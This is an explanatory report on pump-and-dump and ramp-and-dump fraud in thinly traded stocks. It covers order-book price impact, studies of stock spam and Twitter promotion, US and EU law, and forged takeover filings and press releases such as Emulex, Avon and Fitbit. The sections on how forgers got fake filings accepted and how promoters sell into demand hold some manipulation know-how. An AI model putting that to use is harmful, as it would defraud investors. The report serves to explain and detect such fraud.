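# AI-generated false announcements and posts in pump-and-dump fraud, and how exchanges can detect them

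## What a pump-and-dump is and why thinly traded stocks suit it

A pump-and-dump is a securities fraud in which people who hold a stock raise its price with false or misleading claims, then sell their shares at the higher price. People who bought because they believed the claims lose money when the price falls back. The fraud is decades old, and its promoters have moved from telephone calls and mailed newsletters to spam, chat rooms and social media. Some use a forged announcement, which is a press release, filing or news report falsely attributed to a company or news outlet. Others use coordinated accounts, which are social media accounts that look independent but belong to one operation. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video, can create both the forged announcements and the accounts' posts. The fraudsters must still acquire shares, find buyers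 and sell, and those steps leave traces in trading records whether a person or an AI system wrote the claims.

### The four steps

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, describes a pump-and-dump as a scheme in which fraudsters spread false or misleading information to start a rush of buying, then sell their own shares at the inflated price and stop promoting the stock. The price then typically falls. The fraudsters must first have shares to sell, and according to the SEC's investor alert *Fraudulent Stock Promotions*, they may have got them privately at very low cost.

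Promoters can get cheap shares in several ways. US regulators warned in 2014 of fraudsters who buy low-priced, thinly traded shares before they start talking about them, the trade publication ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported. Some companies pay their promoters in stock. The SEC's investor guide, *Microcap Stock* (2013), also describes companies that sold unregistered shares at a deep discount to fraudsters posing as foreign investors, who resold them to Americans. A promoter who paid a cent each for shares quoted at a dollar can profit without any rise in the price, as long as people buy at that price.

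The second step is to find buyers. The channels the SEC lists include social media, investment research websites, newsletters, online advertisements, email, chat rooms, direct mail, newspapers, magazines and radio. Cost explains much of the movement between them. In the 2013 guide, the SEC described "boiler rooms", offices where salespeople make cold calls all day, and noted that spam reached far more people than calls or mass mailings could. It also described press releases containing lies about sales or new products, which reached investors through legitimate financial news sites. According to the SEC's *Social Media and Investing*, social media cut the cost again and made disguise easier. It describes a case in which the SEC accused a person of posting false rumours about two companies from Twitter accounts that mimicked established research firms, allegedly costing investors more than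 $1.5 million. The rumours were negative, so this was the reverse of a pump, but the impersonation required no AI.

In the third step, the fraudsters sell while the price is rising. By then, many of the buyers may know nothing of the original claim. Some investors buy a stock and recommend it to others only because its price is climbing fast, according to *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Innocent people can therefore account for a large share of the orders and posts around a pump, which makes it harder to detect. In the final step, the promotion stops and the price drops. FINRA has seen the selling and the crash happen within seconds, too fast for most other holders to get out.

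### Small companies, thin trading and the public float

The usual target is a microcap, a company whose shares have a small total market value. The SEC's *Microcap Stock Basics (Part 1 of 3)* defines microcaps as companies worth less than $250 million or $300 million, and many are worth far less. Thin trading makes a stock easy to move more directly than small size does, because when very few people are buying and selling, a modest order shifts the price.

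Suppose the only shares on offer in some stock are 500 at $2.00, 500 at $2.10 and 500 at $2.40. Someone who orders 1,500 shares at whatever price is available buys all three lots for $3,250 and raises the last traded price by 20%, from $2.00 to $2.40. In a large company's stock, thousands of shares would be on offer at or very near $2.00, and the same order would barely move the price. Traders use the term "price impact" for how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price.

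Thin trading also makes it hard for the fraudsters to sell. Someone with a million shares in a stock that trades a few thousand a day cannot ordinarily sell them all, because selling would lower the price as readily as buying raised it. The promotion solves this by briefly attracting many buyers. Without them, the SEC observes, the organizers' shares may be close to worthless.

The public float, which is the stock available for outside investors to trade, excluding insiders' holdings, also matters. If a company has 20 million shares and insiders keep 18 million, the float is 2 million. At $4 a share, the company has a market value of $80 million, but the float is worth only $8 million, and a group that owned three quarters of it would leave just 500,000 shares for everybody else. The SEC's *Microcap Stock Basics (Part 3 of 3)* warns that a person or group controlling most of a stock can manipulate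 its price more easily, and that an investor who asks a broker about ownership may not get accurate information.

Thinly traded stocks also suit the fraud because there is often little public information about the companies behind them. A false claim about a large company can be checked by the analysts who follow it, by reporters who can telephone it, and against years of public filings. A microcap may have none of these. When the SEC wrote its 2013 guide, US companies with less than $10 million in assets generally did not have to file reports with the agency, and many that did not file were honest businesses. Someone who reads that such a company has won a large contract often has nothing to check the claim against. Even if the claim is disproved, the correction may not reach the same readers before the promoters finish selling.

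These explanations do not apply equally to every target. A company listed on a stock exchange can still have a tiny float, but it has to file reports, so false claims about it are easier to check than claims about a company that publishes nothing.

### Ramp-and-dump, scalping and paid promotion

Regulators use "ramp-and-dump" for a variant in which the fraudsters first take control of most of the tradable shares and often push the price up with their own trades. The fullest account is in the *Enforcement Reporter* (2020) of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC). The fraudsters choose a small, illiquid company with concentrated ownership and buy a large part of its shares through many nominee accounts, which are brokerage accounts in one person's name that someone else controls. This buying alone normally drives up the price. Next, accomplices on social media persuade victims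 to buy, and the fraudsters start selling to them while the price may rise or stay fairly flat. The price collapses when the fraudsters sell their remaining shares or the victims' money runs out. Such schemes made up about 20% of the manipulation cases the SFC was investigating in 2020.

American usage is looser. FINRA includes buying up a large part of the float in its description of an ordinary pump-and-dump, and associates ramp-and-dump with slower promotion in forums and chats. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025) distinguishes a ramp-and-dump by the organizers' secret control of a large volume of a low-priced stock and their coaching of victims to buy over weeks or months. The distinction still matters for detection because in the SFC's version the price can climb before any message goes out, so a surveillance system triggered by a suspicious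 announcement would start too late.

Scalping means recommending a stock while secretly selling it. The promoter need not say anything false about the company, because the deception concerns the promoter's own plans. In a case against a Canadian couple who ran the website PennyStockChaser, the SEC alleged that they received millions of shares as payment for promotion and sold them around the time their site was predicting huge price rises. A court ordered the couple and their companies to give up more than $3.7 million in profits, and fined the couple $300,000. In December 2022 the SEC (2022) brought a much larger case over exchange-traded stocks. According to its complaint, seven people with hundreds of thousands of followers on Twitter and Discord, a chat platform, bought stocks, told followers that they were buying or holding, and sold once the price or volume rose. The SEC put the fraudulent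 profits at about $100 million. If the allegations are right, checking the posts against company news would have caught little, since the lie was about who was selling.

Unlike a pump-and-dump, paid promotion can be legal. A company may hire someone to praise its stock if the promoter discloses the payment and says nothing fraudulent. But disclosure is weak evidence of honesty. The SEC warns that fraudsters sometimes disclose a payment to look legitimate, and that the named payer may be standing in for a company insider.

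### The legal definitions

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (Title 15 of the U.S. Code) prohibits a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Purpose is difficult to establish because heavy buying that lifts a price is lawful if the buyer simply wants the shares, and the orders may look the same in either case. Until 2010, the provision covered only securities registered on a national exchange. Congress then extended it to the rest of the stock market. Section 9(a)(4) bars people selling a security from making material statements about it to induce others to trade if they know, or have reasonable ground to believe, that the statements are false or misleading.

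Section 10(b) of the same Act is broader. It prohibits manipulative and deceptive devices that break the SEC's rules, and the central rule is 10b-5. That rule, published in the eCFR as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, makes it unlawful to employ a scheme to defraud or to make an untrue statement of a material fact. It also prohibits omitting a material fact when the omission makes a statement misleading, so it can apply to a scalper who tells followers to buy without disclosing plans to sell.

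Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933, also in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, covers paid promotion. Anyone who publishes a description of a security in return for payment from its issuer (the company that issued it), an underwriter or a dealer must fully disclose the payment and its amount. Section 17(b) does not cover unpaid promoters who own a lot of the stock, but they are subject to the fraud rules.

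The European Union (2024) covers most of this in one law, the Market Abuse Regulation, which prohibits attempted as well as completed manipulation. Its definition of manipulation includes spreading false or misleading signals about a security through the media or the internet, where the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false. It also includes securing a dominant position over the supply of a security to fix its price, which fits a ramp-and-dump well. The definition also covers taking a position in a stock, then voicing an opinion on it and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest.

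Under Article 16, the operator of a trading venue must maintain effective systems for preventing and detecting manipulation. It must also report orders and transactions that could amount to manipulation, including cancelled orders, to the national regulator without delay. Brokers have a similar duty to report orders and transactions when they reasonably suspect manipulation. A false post can be manipulation under the regulation, but Article 16 contains no equivalent duty to report posts.

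### Who watches which part of the market

A US exchange, such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, runs a market and decides which companies may list on it. It sees the orders and trades on that market and can order a trading halt, which temporarily stops trading in one stock. Brokers open customers' accounts, check their identities and pass on their orders. FINRA, a not-for-profit organization under SEC oversight, examines brokers and writes rules for them. Those rules require brokers to review trades for signs of manipulation, according to *Manipulative Trading*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. FINRA also supplies surveillance for stock and options markets, so it can look across trading venues, which a single exchange cannot do.

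The SEC makes rules for all of these bodies, sues suspected manipulators in civil court and can suspend trading in a stock for up to 10 days. The Department of Justice brings criminal charges, and it charged the same eight defendants in parallel with the SEC's 2022 case. The claims in complaints and indictments are accusations until a defendant admits them or a court rules on them. Much of what is publicly known about how these schemes run comes from investor alerts, which are staff warnings with no legal force. The alerts describe what regulators have seen, but usually omit the data an outsider would need to count how often it happens.

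Over-the-counter stocks trade without an exchange. Brokers and dealers quote prices to one another, often through systems such as OTC Link, and the companies do not have to meet an exchange's listing standards. SEC Rule 15c2-11 restricts brokers from publishing quotations for companies without current public financial information. Most past US pump-and-dump cases involved stocks from this market, and FINRA says fraudsters historically targeted microcaps there.

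That has been changing. FINRA's *Heightened Threat of Fraud* (2022), a notice to brokers, reported that FINRA, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange had all seen initial public offerings of small exchange-listed companies that might be the subject of such schemes. FINRA's 2026 report describes an increase in fraud involving small exchange-listed companies, with suspected schemes continuing through 2024 and 2025 and now occurring more often months after the offering than at the time of it. Most of the companies operated abroad, and their offerings typically put only a small float into the market. By July 2025, the FBI had seen victims' complaints about ramp-and-dump fraud rise at least 300% from 2024. Complaints are a poor measure of the number of schemes, since one scheme can produce hundreds of them and publicity produces more, but the rise is consistent with the increase FINRA describes.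 Exchanges could once regard most pump-and-dumps as happening on other markets, but with these companies the exchange has approved the listing, runs the market where the fraudsters sell, and holds the order records from the first hour of trading.

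## How false claims move the price of a small stock

A false claim moves a share price only if it leads people to place orders. In a thinly traded stock, a few thousand dollars of buying may be enough to raise the price, so a message can be profitable even if almost every recipient ignores it.

### Price impact in an order book

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the orders waiting to trade. Each order has a price and a number of shares. The book ranks offers to sell from the lowest price up and bids to buy from the highest price down. When an investor places an order to buy immediately, the exchange fills it from the lowest offer up. The price investors see is usually that of the last trade.

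Suppose readers of a false announcement spend $20,000 on a thin stock that last traded at $1.00, and the book holds these offers:

| Price | Shares on offer | Cost of buying them all | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $1.05 | 4,000 | $4,200 | $8,200 |
| $1.10 | 4,000 | $4,400 | $12,600 |
| $1.20 | 2,000 | $2,400 | $15,000 |
| $1.25 | 4,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

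The buyers get 18,000 shares for $20,000, an average of $1.11 each, and the last trade is 25% above the starting price. If they spend the same amount on a heavily traded stock with 5,000 shares on offer at $50.00, they get 400 shares and the price does not move.

A real order book changes as people trade. Some holders of the thin stock would sell at $1.25, which would slow the rise. Others, suspecting that the buyers know something, might withdraw their offers to sell, which would speed it up.

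The economist Yakov Amihud proposed a simple measure of price impact in 2002 that needs only daily prices and volumes. It divides the size of each day's return, ignoring whether the price rose or fell, by the dollar value of that day's trading, and averages the result over a number of days:

ILLIQ = (1/D) × Σ |R_d| / V_d

Here D is the number of days, and R_d and V_d are the return and dollar volume on day d. If the $20,000 was all the trading in the thin stock that day, the day's ratio is 0.25/20,000, or 1.25 percentage points for every $1,000 traded. A large stock that moves 1% on $50 million of trading has a ratio of 0.00002 percentage points per $1,000, about 60,000 times smaller.

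The ratio of price change to trading volume has no value on a day without trades, and many of these stocks have such days. It also falls when volume grows faster than the price moves, so a stock can look easier to trade during a pump than before it. Aggarwal and Wu's *Stock Market Manipulations* (2006) has evidence of this from 142 manipulation cases that the SEC brought between 1990 and 2001. During the manipulation, the stocks were more liquid than a matched sample, and they also had higher returns and volatility.

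### What the holder's own selling does

Price impact reduces the organizer's profit as soon as the selling starts. Suppose the organizer bought 40,000 shares of the thin stock at 60 cents each, for $24,000. At $1.25 they are worth $50,000 on paper, a gain of $26,000. But the order book has bids for only 5,000 shares at $1.20, 5,000 at $1.10, 10,000 at $1.00, 10,000 at 80 cents and 10,000 at 50 cents. Selling everything to those bidders brings in $34,500. The actual gain is $10,500, about 40% of the paper gain, and the last 10,000 shares sell at 50 cents, less than the organizer paid.

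Suppose the promotion is still working, and another $20,000 of buying arrives at $1.25 while the organizer sells. The organizer can sell 16,000 shares to the new buyers and only has to sell 24,000 to the existing bidders. The total is now $44,700, and the gain is $20,700, nearly twice what it was before. The second $20,000 did not raise the price because the organizer supplied every share the new buyers wanted. An outsider looking at a chart would see heavy volume and a flat price, and might conclude that the promotion had failed.

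An organizer can also cause part of the rise by buying the stock. *Spam Works* (Frieder and Zittrain, 2007) describes the case of Jonathan Lebed, a teenager who touted stocks online and later settled with the SEC. His purchases made up between 17% and 46% of a stock's volume for the day. He sent his messages the same day and placed orders to sell in the next session. Three groups of buyers can therefore contribute to the price rise around a promotion: the organizer, people who read the claim, and people who noticed only that the price was going up.

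### What stock spam did to prices

Spam email gave economists a good way to measure how false claims move a small stock's price. Archives hold dated copies of the messages, and a recipient can act on one only by buying the stock, so the response should show in trading data. Most of the researchers ran event studies, in which they lined up many stocks by the day something happened to each and averaged their abnormal returns. An abnormal return is the stock's return minus the return expected that day, given the wider market or similar stocks.

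Laura Frieder, a finance professor, and Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law, searched 1.8 million spam messages for those that touted over-the-counter stocks and checked the candidates by hand. They found more than 500 stocks, which they followed from January 2004 to July 2005. Their control group was 525 randomly chosen stocks that traded in the same market but did not appear in the spam.

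A touted stock was the most actively traded in the sample on 70% of days with touting and 4% of days without. Between the day before a campaign and its heaviest day, touted stocks outperformed the controls by 0.7 percentage points a day, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. From the heaviest day until two days after the campaign, they underperformed the controls by 1.06 points a day, and the evidence for this difference is much stronger.

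Frieder and Zittrain calculated that, in the more intensive half of the campaigns, a spammer who bought at the close on the day before the touting started and sold at the close on its heaviest day would have gained 4.29% on average, before costs. A recipient who bought on the heaviest day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost 5.37%.

The spammer's 4.29% return is for small stakes. In Frieder and Zittrain's example, putting $1,000 into each of 420 campaigns would have earned about $18,000. Even in the most heavily touted fifth of their sample, trading averaged only about $3,400 a day per stock, so anyone trying to sell $50,000 of shares would have pushed the price well below the closing prices used in the calculation. But a spammer who had acquired the shares cheaply long before the campaign would have made far more than 4.29%.

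Very few recipients had to respond to the spam. On the heaviest day for the most aggressively touted stock in the sample, China World Trade Corp., trading totaled $36,842. Frieder and Zittrain calculate that if the average buyer spent $100 and the spammer sent 10 million messages, about 36 recipients per million bought the stock. Both the $100 and the 10 million are guesses, but the share of recipients who bought would still be tiny if either were wrong by a factor of ten.

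The buyers did not have to believe the message. Some people may buy because they think there is a small chance that the sender has real information. Others may know that the claim is worthless but expect other recipients to push the price higher. Many of the messages even disclosed that the sender would be selling. Frieder and Zittrain could not tell these two kinds of buyer apart in their data.

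Frieder and Zittrain found that each additional message in their archive was associated with a same-day return 0.14 percentage points higher in 2004, but only 0.03 points higher in 2005. Over the same period, the associated increase in trading volume rose from 0.68% to 1.16% per message. They suggest that the spammers had learned, and that more of their own selling was now absorbing the demand. They could not observe the spammers' trades, so this remains an inference.

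Rainer Böhme and Thorsten Holz found a smaller price effect in *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets* (2006), which mostly covers messages from 2005. The abnormal return averaged 1.7% on the day of the spam, then -0.9%, +0.9%, -1.1% and -0.9% on the next four days, according to *Does pump and dump spam work?* (2006), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice. These sum to slightly less than zero, so the gain disappeared within the week. Böhme and Holz could get usable price data for only 111 of the 391 touted stocks. The excluded stocks were probably among the least traded, where a given amount of buying moves the price most. They also compared the remaining stocks with broad market indices, which are a poor guide to how a single penny stock would have moved on an ordinary day.

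In *On the effects of stock spam e-mails* (2008), Hanke and Hauser found that spam had significant effects on returns, volume, volatility and the intraday spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer. They concluded that liquidity mattered most in determining how easily a stock could be manipulated. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in their review of this work, report that spamming on several days in a row kept up demand and gave the spammer longer to sell. That would explain why campaigns tended to last for days even though the first message already contained all the information.

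The message's content also made some difference. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2010), in *Gambling in Penny Stocks*, classified 580 spam campaigns from 2004 to 2007 by what the messages contained. Where the message named a short-term target price for the stock, buying before the campaign and selling on its heaviest day gave an abnormal return of 5.85%. Messages about companies outside the United States produced no abnormal return. Neither the length of the message nor a hint of inside information made a significant difference.

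Bouraoui (2015), in *Does 'Pump and Dump' Affect Stock Markets?*, found the same rise and fall in 110 penny stocks between 2006 and 2008. But the studies are not fully independent, because Böhme and Holz, Hanke and Hauser, and Hu and colleagues all took their messages from Leonard Richardson's archive. Frieder and Zittrain's study provides more valuable confirmation because it mainly used a separate archive of reports from internet users around the world.

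### Renault's study of SEC cases and Twitter

The most thorough study of social media and small stocks is a chapter of the economist Thomas Renault's doctoral thesis, *Three essays on the informational efficiency of financial markets* (2017). The chapter includes a survey of SEC cases and an event study of Twitter.

Renault surveyed the 362 civil actions that the SEC classed as market manipulation between 2002 and 2015. He obtained detailed complaints for 273 of them, and 150 described pump-and-dumps. The stock traded over the counter in 86% of these. Press releases were the most common way of spreading the false information (73.3%), followed by email or newsletters (34%), websites (32%), faxes (12.6%) and message boards (10.6%). Many of the defendants allegedly used several channels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. The defendants included company insiders in 60.7% of cases and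 paid promoters in 49.3%. Only two of the SEC's cases involved manipulating prices through Twitter.

These figures come from the SEC's allegations in the cases it chose to bring, so they may be a poor guide to pump-and-dumps in general. Suppose there were 200 schemes, half using press releases and half using anonymous posts. If the SEC caught 30 of the press-release schemes and 10 of the others, press releases would appear in 75% of its cases, although only half of the schemes used them. The SEC could well have caught a larger share of the press-release schemes, since a press release usually names a company and a contact, while an anonymous post may be impossible to trace.

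Renault acknowledges that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of manipulation, and that clumsier schemes are overrepresented among those they catch. The SEC's priorities also affect the count. Manipulation cases involving microcaps rose steeply within three months after the SEC set up a task force on microcap fraud in July 2013. The survey ends in 2015, so it doesn't cover the more recent move towards small exchange-listed companies.

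Renault started his event study from messages so that it wouldn't depend on what the SEC had caught. He collected 7.2 million tweets that mentioned any of 5,087 US over-the-counter stocks between October 2014 and September 2015. He collected them in real time, so the data include posts that users later deleted. He counted a day as an event if the number of tweets about a company exceeded the average of the previous seven days by more than two standard deviations, with at least 20 tweets from 20 different users. The company also had to have a share price of at least $0.10 and a market value above $1 million. Each day ran from one 4 p.m. market close to the next.

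*Pump-and-Dump via Twitter*, LeCompte's summary of the August 2017 version of Renault's paper, reports an average abnormal return of 3.1% on the day before an event and 6.5% on the day itself, followed by a combined loss of 2.5% over the next five days. The loss reversed only about a quarter of the two-day gain, less than one would expect if every event had been a pump-and-dump. This suggests that the sample mixes manipulated stocks with those of companies that people had good reason to discuss. The rise and fall were both larger when Renault included cheaper and smaller stocks.

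One of the most discussed stocks was Wholehealth Products. On October 26, 2014, users posted 2,768 tweets about it, compared with fewer than 30 a day in the previous week. The price rose for a week and then fell sharply. On November 20, after the price had already fallen, the SEC suspended trading because it doubted the accuracy of public information about the company, including claims that linked its prospects to the Ebola outbreak. A suspension is not a finding of fraud, but this sequence is what one would expect in a pump-and-dump.

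Renault also read the tweets about the ten most discussed companies and identified 255 fake accounts. They posted the same messages at different times, changing only the ticker symbol and a few keywords. After a burst of activity, the number of tweets fell almost to zero. He calls this at least suspicious, but he could not link the accounts to anyone who had sold shares. The posts date from before generative models could write convincing messages, and the copied wording made the accounts fairly easy to recognize.

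### Manipulation or honest over-optimism

A rise in a stock's price followed by a fall does not prove fraud. Excited traders can talk each other into paying too much for a stock they sincerely believe in, and the price will drop when they calm down. Investors can also overreact to genuine news. Tweets about the stock may not have caused the rise, since a price jump can itself prompt people to post.

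Capelle-Blancard and Renault (2018), in *Market manipulation 3.0*, tried to separate these explanations. They used the same tweets but set no minimum share price, which gave them 635 events at 318 companies. They identified 156 stock promoters and paid advertisers from the users' posting histories, and also found two accounts that existed to warn people about pump-and-dumps. Then they tested which features of an event were associated with a larger price rise on the day and a larger fall afterwards.

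The results do not support over-optimism as the cause of the later falls. Over-optimism should have made the most enthusiastic tweets precede the deepest falls, but a more positive tone went with a larger rise on the day and had no significant relation to later returns. The results do not support overreaction to news either, because events that coincided with news had no larger reversals than the rest. When at least one of the promoters had tweeted about the stock, the event-day return was 6.1 percentage points higher, other things being equal. The return was 4.3 points lower over the next five days and 10.4 points lower over ten days. Capelle-Blancard and Renault conclude that the evidence favours manipulation.

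Promoters' tweets are only a weak clue to fraud in any particular event, because promoters had tweeted in 63% of the events and promotion can be legal. All the variables together explained only about 8% of the variation in returns on the day and 4% over the following five days. Returns also tended to reverse independently of promoters' activity, which honest over-optimism could explain. For every 10 percentage points that a stock gained on the day, it lost about 1.8 points more over the next five days.

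The mean abnormal return on the event day was 6.9%, but the median was 1.4%, so a minority of stocks with very large jumps accounted for most of the rise. The average later fall was more typical of the stocks, with the mean and median both close to 3%. Many people who bought during a burst of tweets lost money on a stock that had hardly gone up.

Tweets about a company called Ubiquity, which Capelle-Blancard and Renault reproduce, show how hard it is to interpret the order of events. On February 5, 2015, several accounts celebrated a rise of almost 28% that day. Less than two hours after the first of those posts, one of the warning accounts reported that the stock was due to be promoted on February 6. Insiders may have bought before the promotion, news of it may have leaked, or the promoters may have picked Ubiquity because it was already rising. Daily prices and public posts are consistent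 with all three explanations.

Frieder and Zittrain responded more directly to the claim that any stock that jumps will fall back by pairing each touted stock with a small NASDAQ stock whose price had risen by about the same amount over the same days. The touted stocks did significantly worse afterwards. They also searched news databases and found no systematic link between news about a company and the days on which spammers touted it, which counts against overreaction to news as the explanation. The comparison is imperfect because NASDAQ stocks are easier to trade than the touted ones. Still, the spam studies are better evidence than studies of tweets that promotion causes the rise, because spammers choose when to send their messages, while a burst of tweets may be a reaction to the price.

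Pumps are easier to identify in cryptocurrency, because organizers often announce them openly to their followers. *Twitter and cryptocurrency pump-and-dumps* (2023) includes evidence that tweets from people apparently unaware of the pump also had a significant influence. Manipulation and over-optimism can therefore together explain a price rise, with a manipulator starting it and sincere enthusiasts continuing it.

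The newest measurements also come from cryptocurrency. *Microstructure and Manipulation* (2025) uses minute-by-minute data from the Poloniex exchange and reports that insiders did most of their buying in the last hour before a pump. The median return in its profit model was above 100%. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up!* (2026), which covers pumps organized on Telegram, reports a much smaller average rise of 9.98%, and losses of more than 14.84% for people who bought at the peak.

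Neither figure carries over directly to shares, which have regular trading hours, brokers and trading halts. The timing of the Telegram pumps is more informative. The price rose for an average of 14.6 minutes and then fell for 32.1, so the average pump took less than an hour. The studies by Frieder and Zittrain and by Renault used daily prices, which would not show most of a pump that short.

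## False press releases, filings and news reports

Investigators have reconstructed several forged announcements almost minute by minute, so court papers include details of the first hour that are missing from daily prices. In each case, someone got a false claim into a channel that traders trusted. The time left to trade on the claim depended on how quickly the company denied it, which sometimes took less than an hour.

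### From the company to the trader

A US-listed company publishes most of its news through two channels. It pays a newswire, such as PR Newswire or GlobeNewswire, to distribute press releases to newsrooms, financial data services and websites. It also files reports and notices with the SEC through EDGAR, the agency's public database. Journalists write headlines from both, data services send them to traders' screens, and some websites republish releases automatically. Some trading programs act on a headline before anyone has read the release.

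Most checks on press releases and filings are on the sender and happen at or before submission. A newswire checks that the person submitting a release has a client's account. The SEC requires an application before it issues the codes needed to file. Organizations that handle the release or filing later mostly rely on these checks, and none of them can easily find out whether a company has signed the contract it announces.

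An automatic check on filings can be too narrow to catch a fake one. In 2016, Robert Murray, an engineer in Virginia, set out to file a fake offer from a nonexistent company to take over the fitness tracker maker Fitbit. The SEC (2017) later alleged that Murray or someone working with him first submitted the offer with the wrong identification number for Fitbit, and EDGAR immediately rejected it. Five minutes later, they resubmitted it with the right number and EDGAR accepted it.

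Paid distribution has even fewer checks in cryptocurrency. Finance Magnates describes services that sell guaranteed placement on partner websites, with no editor deciding whether to run the release. The firm Chainstory examined 2,893 crypto releases from June to November 2025 and classed the projects behind 62% of them as high-risk or outright scams. This is Chainstory's own classification, and the figure is weak evidence about the wires that listed companies use. But Chainstory attributes the lack of fact-checking to volume, which is a problem for any large wire. A service that sends out thousands of releases a day cannot rigorously verify them, so it leaves the client responsible for their accuracy.

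Corrections go out as separate items, so someone who reads a false release and buys shares may never see the correction. In PR Newswire's *Disregard Release* (2026), which a Canadian local newspaper's website carried, a publisher called Equity Insider asked readers to disregard a release about a Nevada mine that it had issued the same day. The notice gave no reason, and a withdrawn release may be an innocent mistake.

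### Companies that lie and outsiders who forge

A company can publish a false announcement through its own account, or an outsider can forge one in the company's name. Checking the sender's identity may stop the outsider but not the company. An honest company has good reason to expose a forgery as soon as it hears of it. If the company itself issued the false statement, it has an incentive to stand by it, so readers usually have to wait for a regulator or a journalist to disprove it.

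Companies that lie in their own press releases are probably a larger problem in small stocks than forged releases. Renault's figures imply that at least a third of the SEC's pump-and-dump cases involved both a press release and a company insider, though they don't show how many of the releases were forged.

Takeover offers are harder to classify. A bidder can offer to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders and file documents about the offer on EDGAR without the company's consent, so someone who invents a bid does not have to impersonate the target. They can also file under their own name instead of inventing a bidder. The SEC alleged that Nauman Aly, whom the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2018) described as a self-taught investor in Karachi, did this in 2016. His filing allegedly named him and six Chinese investors as owners of 5.1% of Integrated Device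 Technology, a California chipmaker, and announced a proposal to buy the whole company. Even a perfect identity check would not have stopped the filing, because the filer was real and only the content was false.

### Six false announcements by outsiders

Court papers and company statements give most of the main facts for the following six cases.

| Target | False claim | Channel | Largest price move | Time until denial | Profit |
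|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, August 2000 | SEC investigation, chief executive gone, profit restated as a loss | Newswire | Down almost $61 a share | 59 minutes | Over $241,000 |
| Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, December 2012 | Takeover at $13.50 a share | EDGAR | Up 4.6% | Overnight, before the market opened | No sales that day |
| Avon, May 2015 | Takeover at $18.75 a share | EDGAR | Up about 20% | About half an hour | About $5,000 |
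| Integrated Device Technology, April 2016 | 5.1% stake and takeover proposal | EDGAR | Up more than 25% | Not reported | About $425,000 |
| Fitbit, November 2016 | Takeover at $12.50 a share | EDGAR | Up more than 10% | Later the same day | $3,118 |
| Walmart and Litecoin, September 2021 | Walmart to accept Litecoin | Newswire | Litecoin up as much as 33% | Same day | Unknown |

In the Emulex case, the damage followed a news headline more closely than the release itself. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had recently worked for the newswire Internet Wire, had sold Emulex shares short, meaning he had sold borrowed shares and hoped to buy them back at a lower price. The price rose instead, leaving him facing losses of more than $97,000. According to the SEC (2000), he posed as a representative of Emulex and emailed a release to his former employer, which issued it at 9:30 a.m. on August 25. A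 news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex said the release was false.

Jakob profited when the share price fell and again when it recovered. He closed his short position at a profit of more than $54,000, then bought 3,500 shares at the depressed price and sold them three days later for a gain of more than $186,000. He pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud that December, as the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) records.

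*Bulgarian Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the trader Nedko Nedev wrote both the Rocky Mountain and Avon filings and invented a London firm as the bidder in each. He already held both stocks and was losing money on them. The Rocky Mountain offer appeared after the market closed, and the company announced before trading resumed that the offer seemed to be fake. The shares still rose as much as 4.6% above the previous close, and volume increased by about 1,775%.

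The Avon offer appeared on EDGAR at 11:34 a.m. on a trading day. More than 17 million shares, above the volume of a normal full day, traded in the half hour before Bloomberg reported Avon's denial, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading three times. The bid valued Avon at almost three times its market price, which should have made people suspicious. But takeover rumours had circulated for some time, and Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid* notes that one rumoured buyer was TPG Capital, a real firm with a name similar to that of the invented bidder, PTG Capital Partners.

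The SEC (2015) put Nedev's excess profit on Avon at about $5,000. Within three weeks it had obtained a freeze on two brokerage accounts holding about $2 million. According to a later SEC release, it won a default judgment against him in 2020, meaning the court ruled without him contesting the case. The criminal charges remain accusations. The SEC also accused him of issuing a false press release in 2014 about a bid for the insurer Tower Group, but prosecutors later treated the bid as real and charged him with insider trading on it, so the table does not include that case.

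The Fitbit offer contained several warning signs, including a typing error in Fitbit's name. On the day it became public, Reuters journalists found no earlier filings by the bidder and could not reach it at the telephone number in the filing, as Fortune (2016) reported. But the price had already peaked 11 minutes after the filing appeared, and Murray sold over the next three minutes. The stock closed about 5% above its price before the filing. Murray pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received two years in prison, according to the SEC's *Robert W. Murray* (2018).

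In 2021 a forger used a GlobeNewswire account to issue a false press release saying that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Bloomberg News' *Walmart, GlobeNewswire probe fake statement on crypto deal* (2021) acknowledges that Bloomberg, Reuters and CNBC initially covered the release as news. Time reported that Litecoin soared and then lost most of its gain. Walmart (2021) said that it had no relationship with Litecoin and had known nothing about the release. Neither Walmart nor the newswire named a culprit in its statement.

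Only the Rocky Mountain filing concerned a small stock. The Emulex release was meant to lower the share price, and the Walmart release moved a cryptocurrency. These cases are therefore better evidence of how false claims spread than of how most pump-and-dumps work. Forgers may choose large companies partly because they can sell within minutes, which is hard in a thinly traded stock. Aly and Murray both used call options, contracts that give the right to buy shares at a fixed price and can multiply in value when the shares rise only a little. Aly spent $18,500 on them and Murray spent $887, which accounts for much of the difference in their profits.

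The sample also favours large companies because they notice forgeries about themselves and have press offices to deny them. A forged release about a company that nobody follows could move its share price for days, and investors might attribute the later fall to disappointment.

### False filings used as credentials

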